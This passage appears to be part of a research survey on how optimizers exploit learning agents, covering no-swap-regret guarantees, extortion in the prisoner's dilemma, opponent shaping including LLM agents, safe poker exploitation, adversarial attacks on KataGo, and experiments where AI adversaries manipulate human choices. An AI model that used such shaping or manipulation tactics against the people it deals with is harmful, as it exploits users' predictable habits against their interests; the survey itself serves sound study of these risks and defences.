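This scheme works only if the buyer will bid more than the item is worth. Overbidding never helps in ordinary auctions, so a sensible buyer can rule it out from the start. The seller can still exploit such a buyer, but to a lesser extent. In the example, the seller could accept bids of 1/2 throughout and bids of 1/4 only from round 201, charging winners what they bid. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 because that bid's head start lasts until the end of the game. The seller earns 175, which is less than 200 but more than 150.

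A more careful learner can avoid being exploited this way. In the original scheme, the buyer breaks even when the item is worth 1/2, so it has no regret. But it would have finished ahead if it had copied its own behaviour for items worth 1/4 and stopped buying at round 400. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also compares the buyer's play with how it plays at lower values. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can earn no more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

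### Gains that grow with the length of the game

The same weakness is easier to see in a game without private values. In this example from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's. One payoff is set to 0.1 for illustration.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
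| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play bottom while the learner plays right, which gives it 2, but no fixed strategy achieves this often enough to average more than 0. If the optimizer plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

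Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the column with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for the rest.

| After round | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

After round 550, the learner switches from left to right. Middle would now earn it 1 a round, but middle's total is still low because of the first 500 rounds and catches up only as the game ends. The optimizer therefore collects 2 a round for 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The learner ends with a total of 0 and has no regret, because no single column would have earned more. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works the same way against any mean-based learner, and that the optimizer's average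 approaches 1 a round as the first payoff shrinks.

In two kinds of game, a no-regret learner prevents the optimizer from beating the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The first is a zero-sum game, or any game in which the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions, because having no regret is then equivalent to having no swap regret. In other games, the learner can prevent such a gain by using a no-swap-regret algorithm.

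### Why a no-swap-regret learner caps the gain

In the example above, a no-swap-regret learner would keep a separate record of the rounds in which it played right. The optimizer played bottom in all of those rounds, so the learner would see at once that middle would have been better. It would switch to middle, and the optimizer would start losing 2 a round.

The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played a given action, the optimizer used some average mix of its own actions. Since the learner has almost no swap regret, its action was almost a best response to that mix. The optimizer could therefore have produced nearly the same result by committing to the mix, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. This is true for every action the learner uses, so the optimizer can't average much more than the Stackelberg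 value over the whole game.

A learner with small regret can still let the optimizer earn far more than the Stackelberg value. Hartline gives a game in which the learner's right-hand action beats its left-hand one by a small amount, ε, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learner chooses left. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with an average regret of r can choose left in a fraction r/ε of the rounds. With ε = 0.01 and a regret of 0.005 a round, the optimizer can earn 0.5 a round. To bring this down to 0.05, the learner has to reduce its regret to 0.0005. If regret starts at 1 and falls in proportion to 1/√T, that takes 4 million rounds. A no-swap-regret guarantee may therefore give little protection in a negotiation that lasts twenty rounds.

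A learner needs a no-swap-regret guarantee to hold an optimizer to the Stackelberg value in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that if a learning algorithm can end up with a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value. They take the sequence of payoffs that causes the regret and design a game in which the optimizer earns half of whatever the learner would have gained by swapping its actions. The Stackelberg value of this game is at most 0, because a learner that best-responds has nothing to gain by swapping.

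Learners that adapt faster can also be exploited. Online gradient descent adjusts its mix of actions after each round in the direction that would have increased its payoff. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a game with three actions on each side in which the optimizer waits until such a learner has settled on one action, then switches to a move that makes another action better for the learner. By repeating this, the optimizer keeps the learner changing actions and beats the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows with the number of rounds.

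### Private information, budgets and groups of learners

Protection is harder when the learner has private information, such as how much an item is worth to it today. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value is not enough, because in some games an optimizer can still gain in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner also has to compare its behaviour across values, as Braverman's buyer does.

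Their solution treats a complete plan, such as "bid low if the item is worth 1/4 and high otherwise", as a single action, and requires that the learner could not have done better by replacing one plan with another. They call any shortfall from this standard "polytope swap regret", and prove that keeping it low limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value. The running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans, which is 10⁵, or 100,000, for 10 actions and 5 possible values. They conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

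A learner without a budget limit can protect itself from manipulation and keep its regret low by making calibrated forecasts (ones that match the observed frequencies) and best-responding to them. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with a limited budget cannot guarantee low regret, even with the calibration that prevents manipulation.

When there are several learners, the optimizer can end up below the benchmark. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each choose red or blue, and both score if they match. The optimizer makes no choices. It gets 1 if the first learner chooses red and the second blue, −1 if they choose the reverse, and 0 if they match. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the optimizer an average of 0. But two no-regret learners can cycle forever through red-red,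 blue-blue and blue-red, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3 a round. D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark, which allows for such correlations between the learners' choices.

However, having many learners does not prevent exploitation. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace owner who faces many independent sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. The sellers' choices can become correlated through the history they all see, even though they do not communicate with each other.

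Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the whole group if every seller adopts them, even when the sellers do not know what the owner wants. But the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no known method does this quickly for all games. This slow computation seems unavoidable. Collina and colleagues describe a game in which the owner can earn whatever one of two sellers would gain by switching to a better action. The sellers can keep the owner's earnings at zero only by playing an equilibrium between themselves, so any fast algorithm that protected them in every game would also find equilibria quickly.

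### The difficulty of planning the best manipulation

An optimizer that knows a learner's exact rule still has to find the best sequence of moves. Deng and colleagues treat this as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's running totals define a point in space, each of the optimizer's moves pushes the point in some direction, and the region it is in determines what the learner does next. Checking every sequence is infeasible, since ten actions and 100 rounds allow 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

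In general, an optimizer has no efficient way to compute the best plan against a learner. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first such result, for a learner that always plays the action with the best record. That result concerned the difference between a perfect score and one a single point lower. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) then showed that against multiplicative weights, an efficient optimizer must in some games lose a fixed amount per round compared with the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that may randomise. All of these results assume, as most computer scientists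 believe, that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

The proof by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis builds a game around a hard puzzle, which is to find a large set of points in a network with no two linked. In the game, the optimizer can choose a point, raise the learner's total for the corresponding action, and then earn from that action as the total falls. For instance, it might spend 150 rounds raising the total from −100 to 50, then earn up to 1 a round for 50 rounds while the total falls back to zero. If it has raised the totals for two linked points, an "alarm" action gets a higher total than either, so the learner plays that action and the optimizer earns nothing. A plan that earns nearly as much as possible therefore identifies a large set of unlinked points.

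The optimizer's problem is easier in zero-sum games. It can best-respond to the learner's current mix of actions in every round, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that its total payoff then falls short of the best possible plan's by no more than the learner's regret. In rock-paper-scissors against multiplicative weights, the optimizer does this by cycling through rock, scissors and paper. After rock, the learner leans towards paper, so the optimizer plays scissors. The learner then leans towards rock, so the optimizer plays paper. After that, the learner's three actions have equal total payoffs again.

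The gain is small, though. If the learner's weights change by about 1% for each point, the optimizer averages 0.0033 points a round, or 33 points in 10,000 rounds. Luck alone would typically move the score by about 80 points in either direction. The optimizer in Deng and colleagues' three-column game earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds.

The hardness results do not protect a learner in simple games like that three-column game, where the optimizer needs to switch only once, halfway through. They rule out a method that is both fast and nearly optimal in every game, but do not establish how hard any particular game is. The games in the proof are artificial, and they grow larger as the number of rounds increases. The optimizer can also settle for much less than the optimum. The loss that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove unavoidable is at most 1/48 of the largest possible payoff per round, so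 a fast method whose loss never exceeded a twentieth of that payoff would not contradict their theorem. A Stackelberg strategy is easy to compute when the learner has no private information, and it gives the optimizer at least its equilibrium payoff.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The learners described so far judge their actions round by round. A counterpart that adjusts its whole strategy to raise its long-run average payoff has a different weakness, which William Press and Freeman Dyson identified in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

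Press and Dyson showed that when the game repeats indefinitely, one player can impose a linear relation between the two average scores:

s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1)

Here s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the counterpart's, and 1 is what each would get from mutual defection. If χ is 3, the extortioner's gain above that level is three times the counterpart's, whatever the counterpart does.

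The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, and it cooperates with a set probability after each of the four possible outcomes. Over a long game, it must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so these changes average zero. The extortioner chooses its probabilities so that the expected change after each outcome is proportional to (its own payoff − 1) − χ × (the counterpart's payoff − 1). That quantity must then also average zero, which gives the relation above.

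For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the counterpart cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the counterpart always defects, both players get 1. If it always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. Full cooperation is the counterpart's best response, so a counterpart that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully and earning 1.91, compared with the 3 it would earn with a fair partner.

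A no-regret learner would learn to defect almost every time, because it judges its own moves while holding the other player's fixed, and by that comparison defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating. Both players would then average about 1 per round. The extortion fails, but the learner earns 0.91 less per round than it would by submitting. Two extortioners who play each other also end up with 1 each.

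A counterpart who understands the extortion strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms, which Press and Dyson compare to an ultimatum game. Extortion works best on a counterpart that adapts without reasoning about why its partner behaves as it does. Experimenters have also tried it on people.

### Agents that learn to shape other learners

Press and Dyson found their strategies with algebra. Opponent shaping is a family of methods by which an agent learns for itself how to influence what another learner learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early version, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). An ordinary learning agent improves its strategy as if the other agent's strategy would stay the same. A LOLA agent predicts the other's next learning step and improves its own strategy with that step taken into account. If θ₁ and θ₂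 are the numbers that define the two strategies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, and η is the size of the other agent's learning steps, a LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

where an ordinary agent would try to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Suppose the first of two agents chooses a number x and scores y − x²/2, where y is the number the second agent chooses, and the second agent scores best when y matches x. An ordinary learner in the first role accounts only for the x²/2 it loses, so it lowers x to 0. The second agent then lowers y to 0 as well, and the first scores nothing. A LOLA agent that expects the second agent to close 20% of the gap between y and x at each step settles on x = 0.2 and eventually scores 0.18 a round. The best fixed choice is x = 1, which scores 0.5 a round, the Stackelberg value, once the second agent has caught up. The LOLA agent scores less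 because it looks only one learning step ahead.

Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, while two ordinary learners defected. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner when they played each other.

LOLA needs a model of how its counterpart learns, a requirement that Chris Lu and colleagues removed in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). Their agent treats a whole game, followed by the counterpart's update, as one move in a longer game, and learns by trial and error which behaviour increases its reward over many updates. Against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, it discovered extortion without being given Press and Dyson's formula.

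Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi adapted this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their models steered other learning models into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In a repeated stag hunt, the same method improved coordination and raised the joint payoff. The counterparts were being trained as they played, so each round could change how they would act in later games. A language model whose weights stay fixed during a negotiation can adapt only to what is in its context, so a shaping agent has much less opportunity to influence its behaviour.

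## Exploiting safely when the model of the counterpart may be wrong

An optimizer that knows its counterpart's learning rule can plan a whole game in advance, but it usually has to guess that rule from limited evidence. The more closely it fits its strategy to the counterpart's supposed errors, the more it gains if the guess is right, and the more it can lose if the guess is wrong, the counterpart changes, or the counterpart was faking the errors.

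In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) work out this trade-off exactly for matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random and average 0. Suppose the agent believes that its counterpart always shows heads. It acts on that belief by showing heads in a share λ of the rounds, and chooses at random in the rest. If the belief is right, the agent averages λ. If the counterpart always shows tails instead, the agent averages −λ. A fully informed player would earn 1 in either case, so the agent falls short by 1 − λ when it is right and by 1 + λ when it is wrong. These shortfalls add up to 2 for every λ, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy has a smaller total.

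In matching pennies, each unit of gain therefore costs one unit of exposure. Many larger games offer better terms.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first measured how badly a best response can fail. They studied two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands, counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They reported results in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against A60, but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other programs they tried.

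Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game. In that game, the counterpart follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can against the agent. The agent's strategy then maximises

p × g − (1 − p) × ε

where g is its gain above the game's value if the model is right, and ε is its exposure, measured by its exploitability. At p = 0 the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model. In between, it accepts another unit of exposure only if that adds at least (1 − p)/p to its gain, which is a third of a unit at p = 0.75 and a ninth at p = 0.9. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same exposure or less gains more against the model.

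A restricted response does better than playing the best response in some rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the others. Against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, the restricted response for any p between 2/3 and 8/9 is to play rock in a third of the rounds and paper in the rest. It gains 0.167 a round at an exposure of 0.333, twice as much as a mixture of constant paper and equilibrium play gains at the same exposure.

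For the poker programs, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each restricted response had an exposure of about 100 millibets a hand in the simplified game they used for the calculations. The table gives their results in the full game for four of the seven programs, but the averages cover all seven and the equilibrium player.

| Program modelled | Equilibrium play against it | Restricted response against it | Best response against it | Restricted response, average | Best response, average |
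|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 | 58 | −11 |

Playing cautiously gives up little against S1399, which was close to equilibrium, but almost three quarters of the possible gain against A60. It also doesn't guarantee a better average than equilibrium play. Equilibrium play averaged 56 against the same field, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less.

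A restricted response also tolerates small errors in the model. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. With restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111. Johanson and colleagues then had a program switch among four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. It beat equilibrium play when it used restricted responses, but did poorly when it used best responses, in 1,000-hand matches against two programs that none of the four was built to exploit.

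### Small errors are the riskiest to exploit

How much an agent can gain with little exposure depends on the counterpart. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed curves of gain against exposure for Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game, assuming a perfect model of the opponent. Against a player who called far too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 obtained 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exposure. Against a player who deviated only slightly from equilibrium, low-exposure responses gained almost nothing. The full best response to the opponent who deviated least was the most exploitable strategy on any of the curves and could lose as much as 3.01 chips a hand.

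This happens because many actions are almost equally good against a player close to equilibrium. A best response still plays whichever is slightly better every time, which makes it extreme and predictable. Caen and colleagues' poker agent, which lost money when it tried to exploit small errors, may have had the same problem.

Li and Huang built an agent that counts its opponent's actions and treats a frequency as an error only when its difference from the equilibrium frequency is statistically significant. The agent then assumes the smallest error consistent with the evidence, computes restricted responses for several values of p, and calculates the worst possible loss from each one. It plays a response only if that loss is within a limit, which Li and Huang set at 0.15 chips a hand. The worst-case calculation doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a mistake in the model can reduce the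 agent's profit but cannot push its expected loss over the limit.

Towards the end of 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents, the agent was gaining an average of 0.209 chips a hand. A player who knew each opponent's exact strategy would have gained 1.169. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to an opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it and then switched to the best counter-strategy. A version of the agent without the budget lost 1.25 chips a hand to the same opponent.

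The agent missed much of the profit because it was slow to confirm its opponents' errors. To establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, it needs to observe the relevant situation about a thousand times, but that situation comes up only tens of times in 800 hands. Of 12 opponents with small errors spread across their play, the agent exploited one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. The method also requires a zero-sum game small enough for a computer to search completely, which rules out most negotiations.

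### Staking only what the counterpart has given away

A budget of 0.15 chips a hand still allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked whether an agent could exploit its opponent with no risk of averaging less than the game's value over the whole match. They found that some games allow this, though they had earlier conjectured that it was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

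Safe exploitation requires that the counterpart can make a gift. A gift is a strategy that does worse than a best response against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, so the agent profits from it without taking any risk. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have no gifts, because every move does equally well against a player who chooses at random. In these games, an agent has to take a risk to exploit even a very predictable opponent.

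Suppose the counterpart in matching pennies can also stand its coin on edge, which gives the agent 0.5 whatever the agent shows. The value of the game is still 0, so this move is a gift to the agent. In one of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, the agent keeps a balance of what it has gained above the game's value. It plays a best response to its model only when the balance is at least as large as the most it could lose by doing so in the next round. If the agent thinks its counterpart favours heads, its best response is to show heads every time. It could lose 1 by showing heads, so it waits until its balance reaches 1.

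| Round | Balance before | Agent's strategy | Counterpart shows | Agent's expected gain | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Heads half the time | Edge | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Heads half the time | Heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Heads half the time | Edge | +0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Always heads | Heads | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Always heads | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Always heads | Tails | −1 | 0 |

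After round 6, the agent goes back to choosing at random. The counterpart has taken back everything it lost, but it cannot push the agent's expected total below 0. The balance records what the agent's mix of actions would earn on average against the counterpart's actual move, so a lucky flip doesn't let the agent take more risk. In poker, the agent also can't tell what the counterpart would have done with other cards, so the algorithm credits the agent only with the mistake it saw and assumes that the counterpart would have played perfectly otherwise.

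These algorithms require an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to guarantee the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy instead of the game's value. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly use a standard of safety that accounts for the possibility that an agent's strategy may be exploitable before it tries to exploit anyone.

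An agent that accepts a small, fixed loss has many more opportunities to exploit its counterpart. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games, where both players have the same options and payoffs, an agent can limit its total expected loss to a constant, however long the game lasts. Its winnings against an exploitable opponent can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

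Ordinary matching pennies shows how little an agent may need to risk. Suppose it starts with a balance of 0.1 and its counterpart always shows heads. The agent shows heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise chooses at random, which risks 0.1 and gains 0.1. If it stakes its whole balance each round, the balance grows to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and from the fifth round the agent can show heads every time. A single tails in the first four rounds would wipe out the balance, but the agent would be down only 0.1 overall. Against a less predictable counterpart, it would do better to stake only part of the balance each round.

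### A superhuman Go program that amateurs' victims can beat

A weaker player can still exploit a stronger one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacking programs instead trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used its neural network to predict its replies when they searched for a move.

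The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and repeated the training. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions for each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

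The attackers don't play Go well, and they lose to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. Human experts have learned the ring attack and can consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the retrained versions defended well against the original attacker. But when researchers trained that attacker further, it won 47% of its games against one retrained version. A new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which had received more than twice as much defensive training. The added training had blocked particular lines of attack but had not fixed the underlying weakness.

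Playing a best response leaves an agent exposed to other opponents, and the attackers' poor general play is an extreme case of this. It did no harm because they only had to beat KataGo. They also had little uncertainty about KataGo, since they could run a copy of it. An exploiter could also run a copy of an AI negotiator built on a publicly available model, although it might still have to guess the negotiator's private instructions. If the counterpart is a person, the exploiter has no copy on which to test thousands of strategies.

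### Language models that estimate their opponents

A language model can also be the exploiter, and several recent systems help it model its opponent. *SOM* (2026) makes the model describe explicitly how the opponent decides before it predicts a move. *SAGE* (2026) gives the model both an equilibrium strategy and an estimate of the opponent's type. In one example from Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the prize is worth 1 and the equilibrium strategy bids 1 in 91% of cases. The system estimates with near certainty that its opponent always bids the value of the prize, so it bids 2 and wins with a low card. In another example, it estimates a probability of about 80% that the opponent follows this rule, and it bids 4 to beat an expected 3.

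An equilibrium strategy also makes these two bids some of the time (8% and 36%), so an agent loses nothing by making them against an equilibrium opponent. It could still lose to an opponent who anticipated them.

The estimate of the opponent is often the weak point. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie and Zhao (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs with known rules for updating their beliefs. Training often improved the models' play without giving them an accurate picture of the opponent. Xie and Zhao then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the probabilities of the opponent's actions. Its predictions improved when it was given the opponent's type and settings, but got worse when it had to infer them from past play. Training on examples without those details narrowed the gap, though not equally for every opponent. A frontier model was also better at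 using information about an opponent's beliefs than at inferring it.

### Exploiters with thousands of counterparts

The safeguards above suit an agent that plays one important match and must not lose it. A company whose agent deals with thousands of people needs only a good average result, and can treat the p in a restricted Nash response as the share of counterparts who behave as the model predicts. Its average profit is then p × g − (1 − p) × ε if all the others counter the agent perfectly. Most of them won't, so the company can profitably take more risk than the formula recommends.

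In Johanson and colleagues' results, the best response to A60 lost an average of 472 millibets a hand to the seven other programs, while the restricted response won about 7 millibets a hand from them. But the best response won so much more from A60 itself that it would earn more overall if at least 24% of opponents played like A60. With 24% of such opponents, it would earn more despite losing about three matches in four.

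The average result is also more dependable over many interactions. Johanson and colleagues note that a typical player with an edge of 10 millibets a hand needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. Two players would rarely play that many hands, but a company could have that many interactions across all its customers. It could also pool its observations of them. Li and Huang's agent needed a thousand observations to confirm an error, which is more than one 800-hand match can provide, but a hundred matches against similar opponents would supply several thousand.

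Individual defences are less effective against an exploiter of this kind. If a counterpart detects an anomaly and refuses to trade, as in Alon and colleagues' simulations, the company loses only that customer's business. It is more vulnerable to a change that affects many counterparts at once. People can warn one another about a trick, and if thousands of customers use the same AI negotiator, a single update could make the company's strategy fail against all of them.

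## Experiments in which machines exploit people

An exploiter can build a model to stand in for a person it cannot copy. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices, let a second program practise manipulating it, and then tested that program on real people. This is the clearest case of a machine exploiting people through a model of how they choose. In other experiments, machines gained an advantage by following a fixed rule or bargaining well, and in some they gained none.

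### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained recurrent neural networks to predict each person's next choice, using records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. Such networks carry a summary of past events from one step to the next. The researchers kept them tiny, with 3 to 10 units, partly so that the predictions would hold up better in unfamiliar situations.

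Next, they froze the network and trained the adversary against it by trial and error. The adversary controlled either the rewards the simulated person received or the symbols it saw, and earned its own reward when the simulated person produced the target behaviour. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than real people could complete.

Finally, new people replaced the simulated person. In two of the three tasks, the network continued to track each person's choices and update its summary of them. The adversary used that summary to decide what to do next.

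In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, and each choice paid either one cent or nothing. The adversary's goal was to make them favour one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. People saw only the reward on the square they chose. Someone with no preference would choose the target half the time, but the 157 new participants chose it 70% of the time.

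In simulations, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them. Occasional rewards were enough to keep the person on the target, and the adversary gave them more often if the person strayed. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing, and went straight back to the target. For these people, the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after each failed try.

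These tactics depended on human habits. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and this adversary steered the algorithm to the target 73% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries in simulation, the one trained on people got the algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got the model of people to choose it 58% of the time. Most of the advantage disappeared when the counterpart learned differently, as one would expect if the advantage came from a model of the counterpart.

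However, the experiment measured which square people preferred, not whether the manipulation made them poorer. A person who always chose the target would collect all 25 of its rewards, as many as someone who always chose the other square.

The second task tested attention. In each of 350 trials, people had to press a key if they saw a common symbol and hold back if they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. It did not see how anyone responded, so it exploited a weakness of the average person rather than adapting to individuals. People made an average of 11.7 mistakes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more prone to error, but spread them out enough that nobody could relax for most of the task and concentrate only at the end.

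### One model, two objectives

The third task was the ten-round trust game, in which a trustee decides how much of an investor's tripled stake to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries against the same model of investors, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalize the two players' total earnings. The second adversary's only reward signal was a penalty at the end of the game for any gap between those totals.

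Both had to persuade people to invest. The earner began with high repayments, sometimes returning as much as 75% of the tripled sum to a person who had invested little. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

If an investor sends I of their 20 units and the equaliser, as trustee, returns R, the investor ends the round with 20 − I + R and the trustee with 3I − R. These are equal when R = 2I − 10, so the trustee should return 10 of the 30 units it receives for an investment of 10, and 30 of the 60 it receives for an investment of 20. If the investor sends less than 5, no repayment can make the two amounts equal, because the investor has already kept more than the trustee receives. The equaliser therefore also repaid small investments generously in the early rounds, which raised later investments enough for it to equalise the totals.

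Each adversary achieved its aim with new people. The earner, which faced 209 people, made significantly more than either the equaliser or a trustee that repaid at random. The equaliser, which faced 155, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did. A model of how people respond to repayments can therefore be used to produce a fair outcome as well as an exploitative one.

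But a random trustee is easy to beat, because it returns half of what it receives on average, even in the last round, and ignores everything the investor does. Beating it does not show that the adversary would earn more than a human trustee or a simple rule, such as returning 40% until the last round and then nothing. The network was also trained only on people who faced random trustees, so its predictions of how people would react to a deliberate strategy were extrapolations. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

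Averages also hide differences between people. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined reward manipulation in the same kinds of choice and attention tasks. In that study, 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and a person's earlier behaviour predicted their susceptibility fairly well (an absolute correlation of 0.60). An exploiter could use such predictions to select targets. George and colleagues propose using them to protect users, by fitting a small model to each user's activity and flagging changes that suggest someone is manipulating the rewards.

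### The same opponent as a person or a slot machine

The artificial opponents in *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) had to learn each person's habits within a game of 60 rounds, without records of earlier players. In each round, the person had 1.3 seconds to guess which of two options was right. A correct guess won a point and a wrong one gave the opponent a point, so anyone who guessed at random would break even on average.

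One opponent ignored the person and chose one option 65% of the time. The other three learned, and differed in their depth of mentalising. The depth-0 opponent tracked how often the person had recently chosen each option. The depth-1 opponent assumed that the person was tracking its choices in the same way, and predicted what the person would come to expect. The depth-2 opponent estimated whether the person was at depth 0 or depth 1.

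Each of the 26 people in the analysis played against all four programs twice. In one version they played hide-and-seek, looking for someone behind a wall or a tree, and believed they were playing against other people in the room. In the other version they chose between two slot machines. The programs and the feedback were otherwise the same.

People finished the average hide-and-seek game 1.79 points ahead, which corresponds to guessing correctly in 51.5% of rounds. They finished the average slot-machine session 1.28 points behind, which corresponds to 48.9%. In hide-and-seek, they drew with the depth-2 opponent and beat all the others. At the slot machines, they roughly broke even with the depth-0 opponent and lost to the two deeper ones.

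The framing made no difference against the opponent that did not learn, so people were probably not just trying harder when they thought they had human rivals. At the slot machines, people tended to repeat their last choice and to follow whichever machine had just won, which made them easy to predict. In hide-and-seek, they switched more often and came closer to the best response to each opponent.

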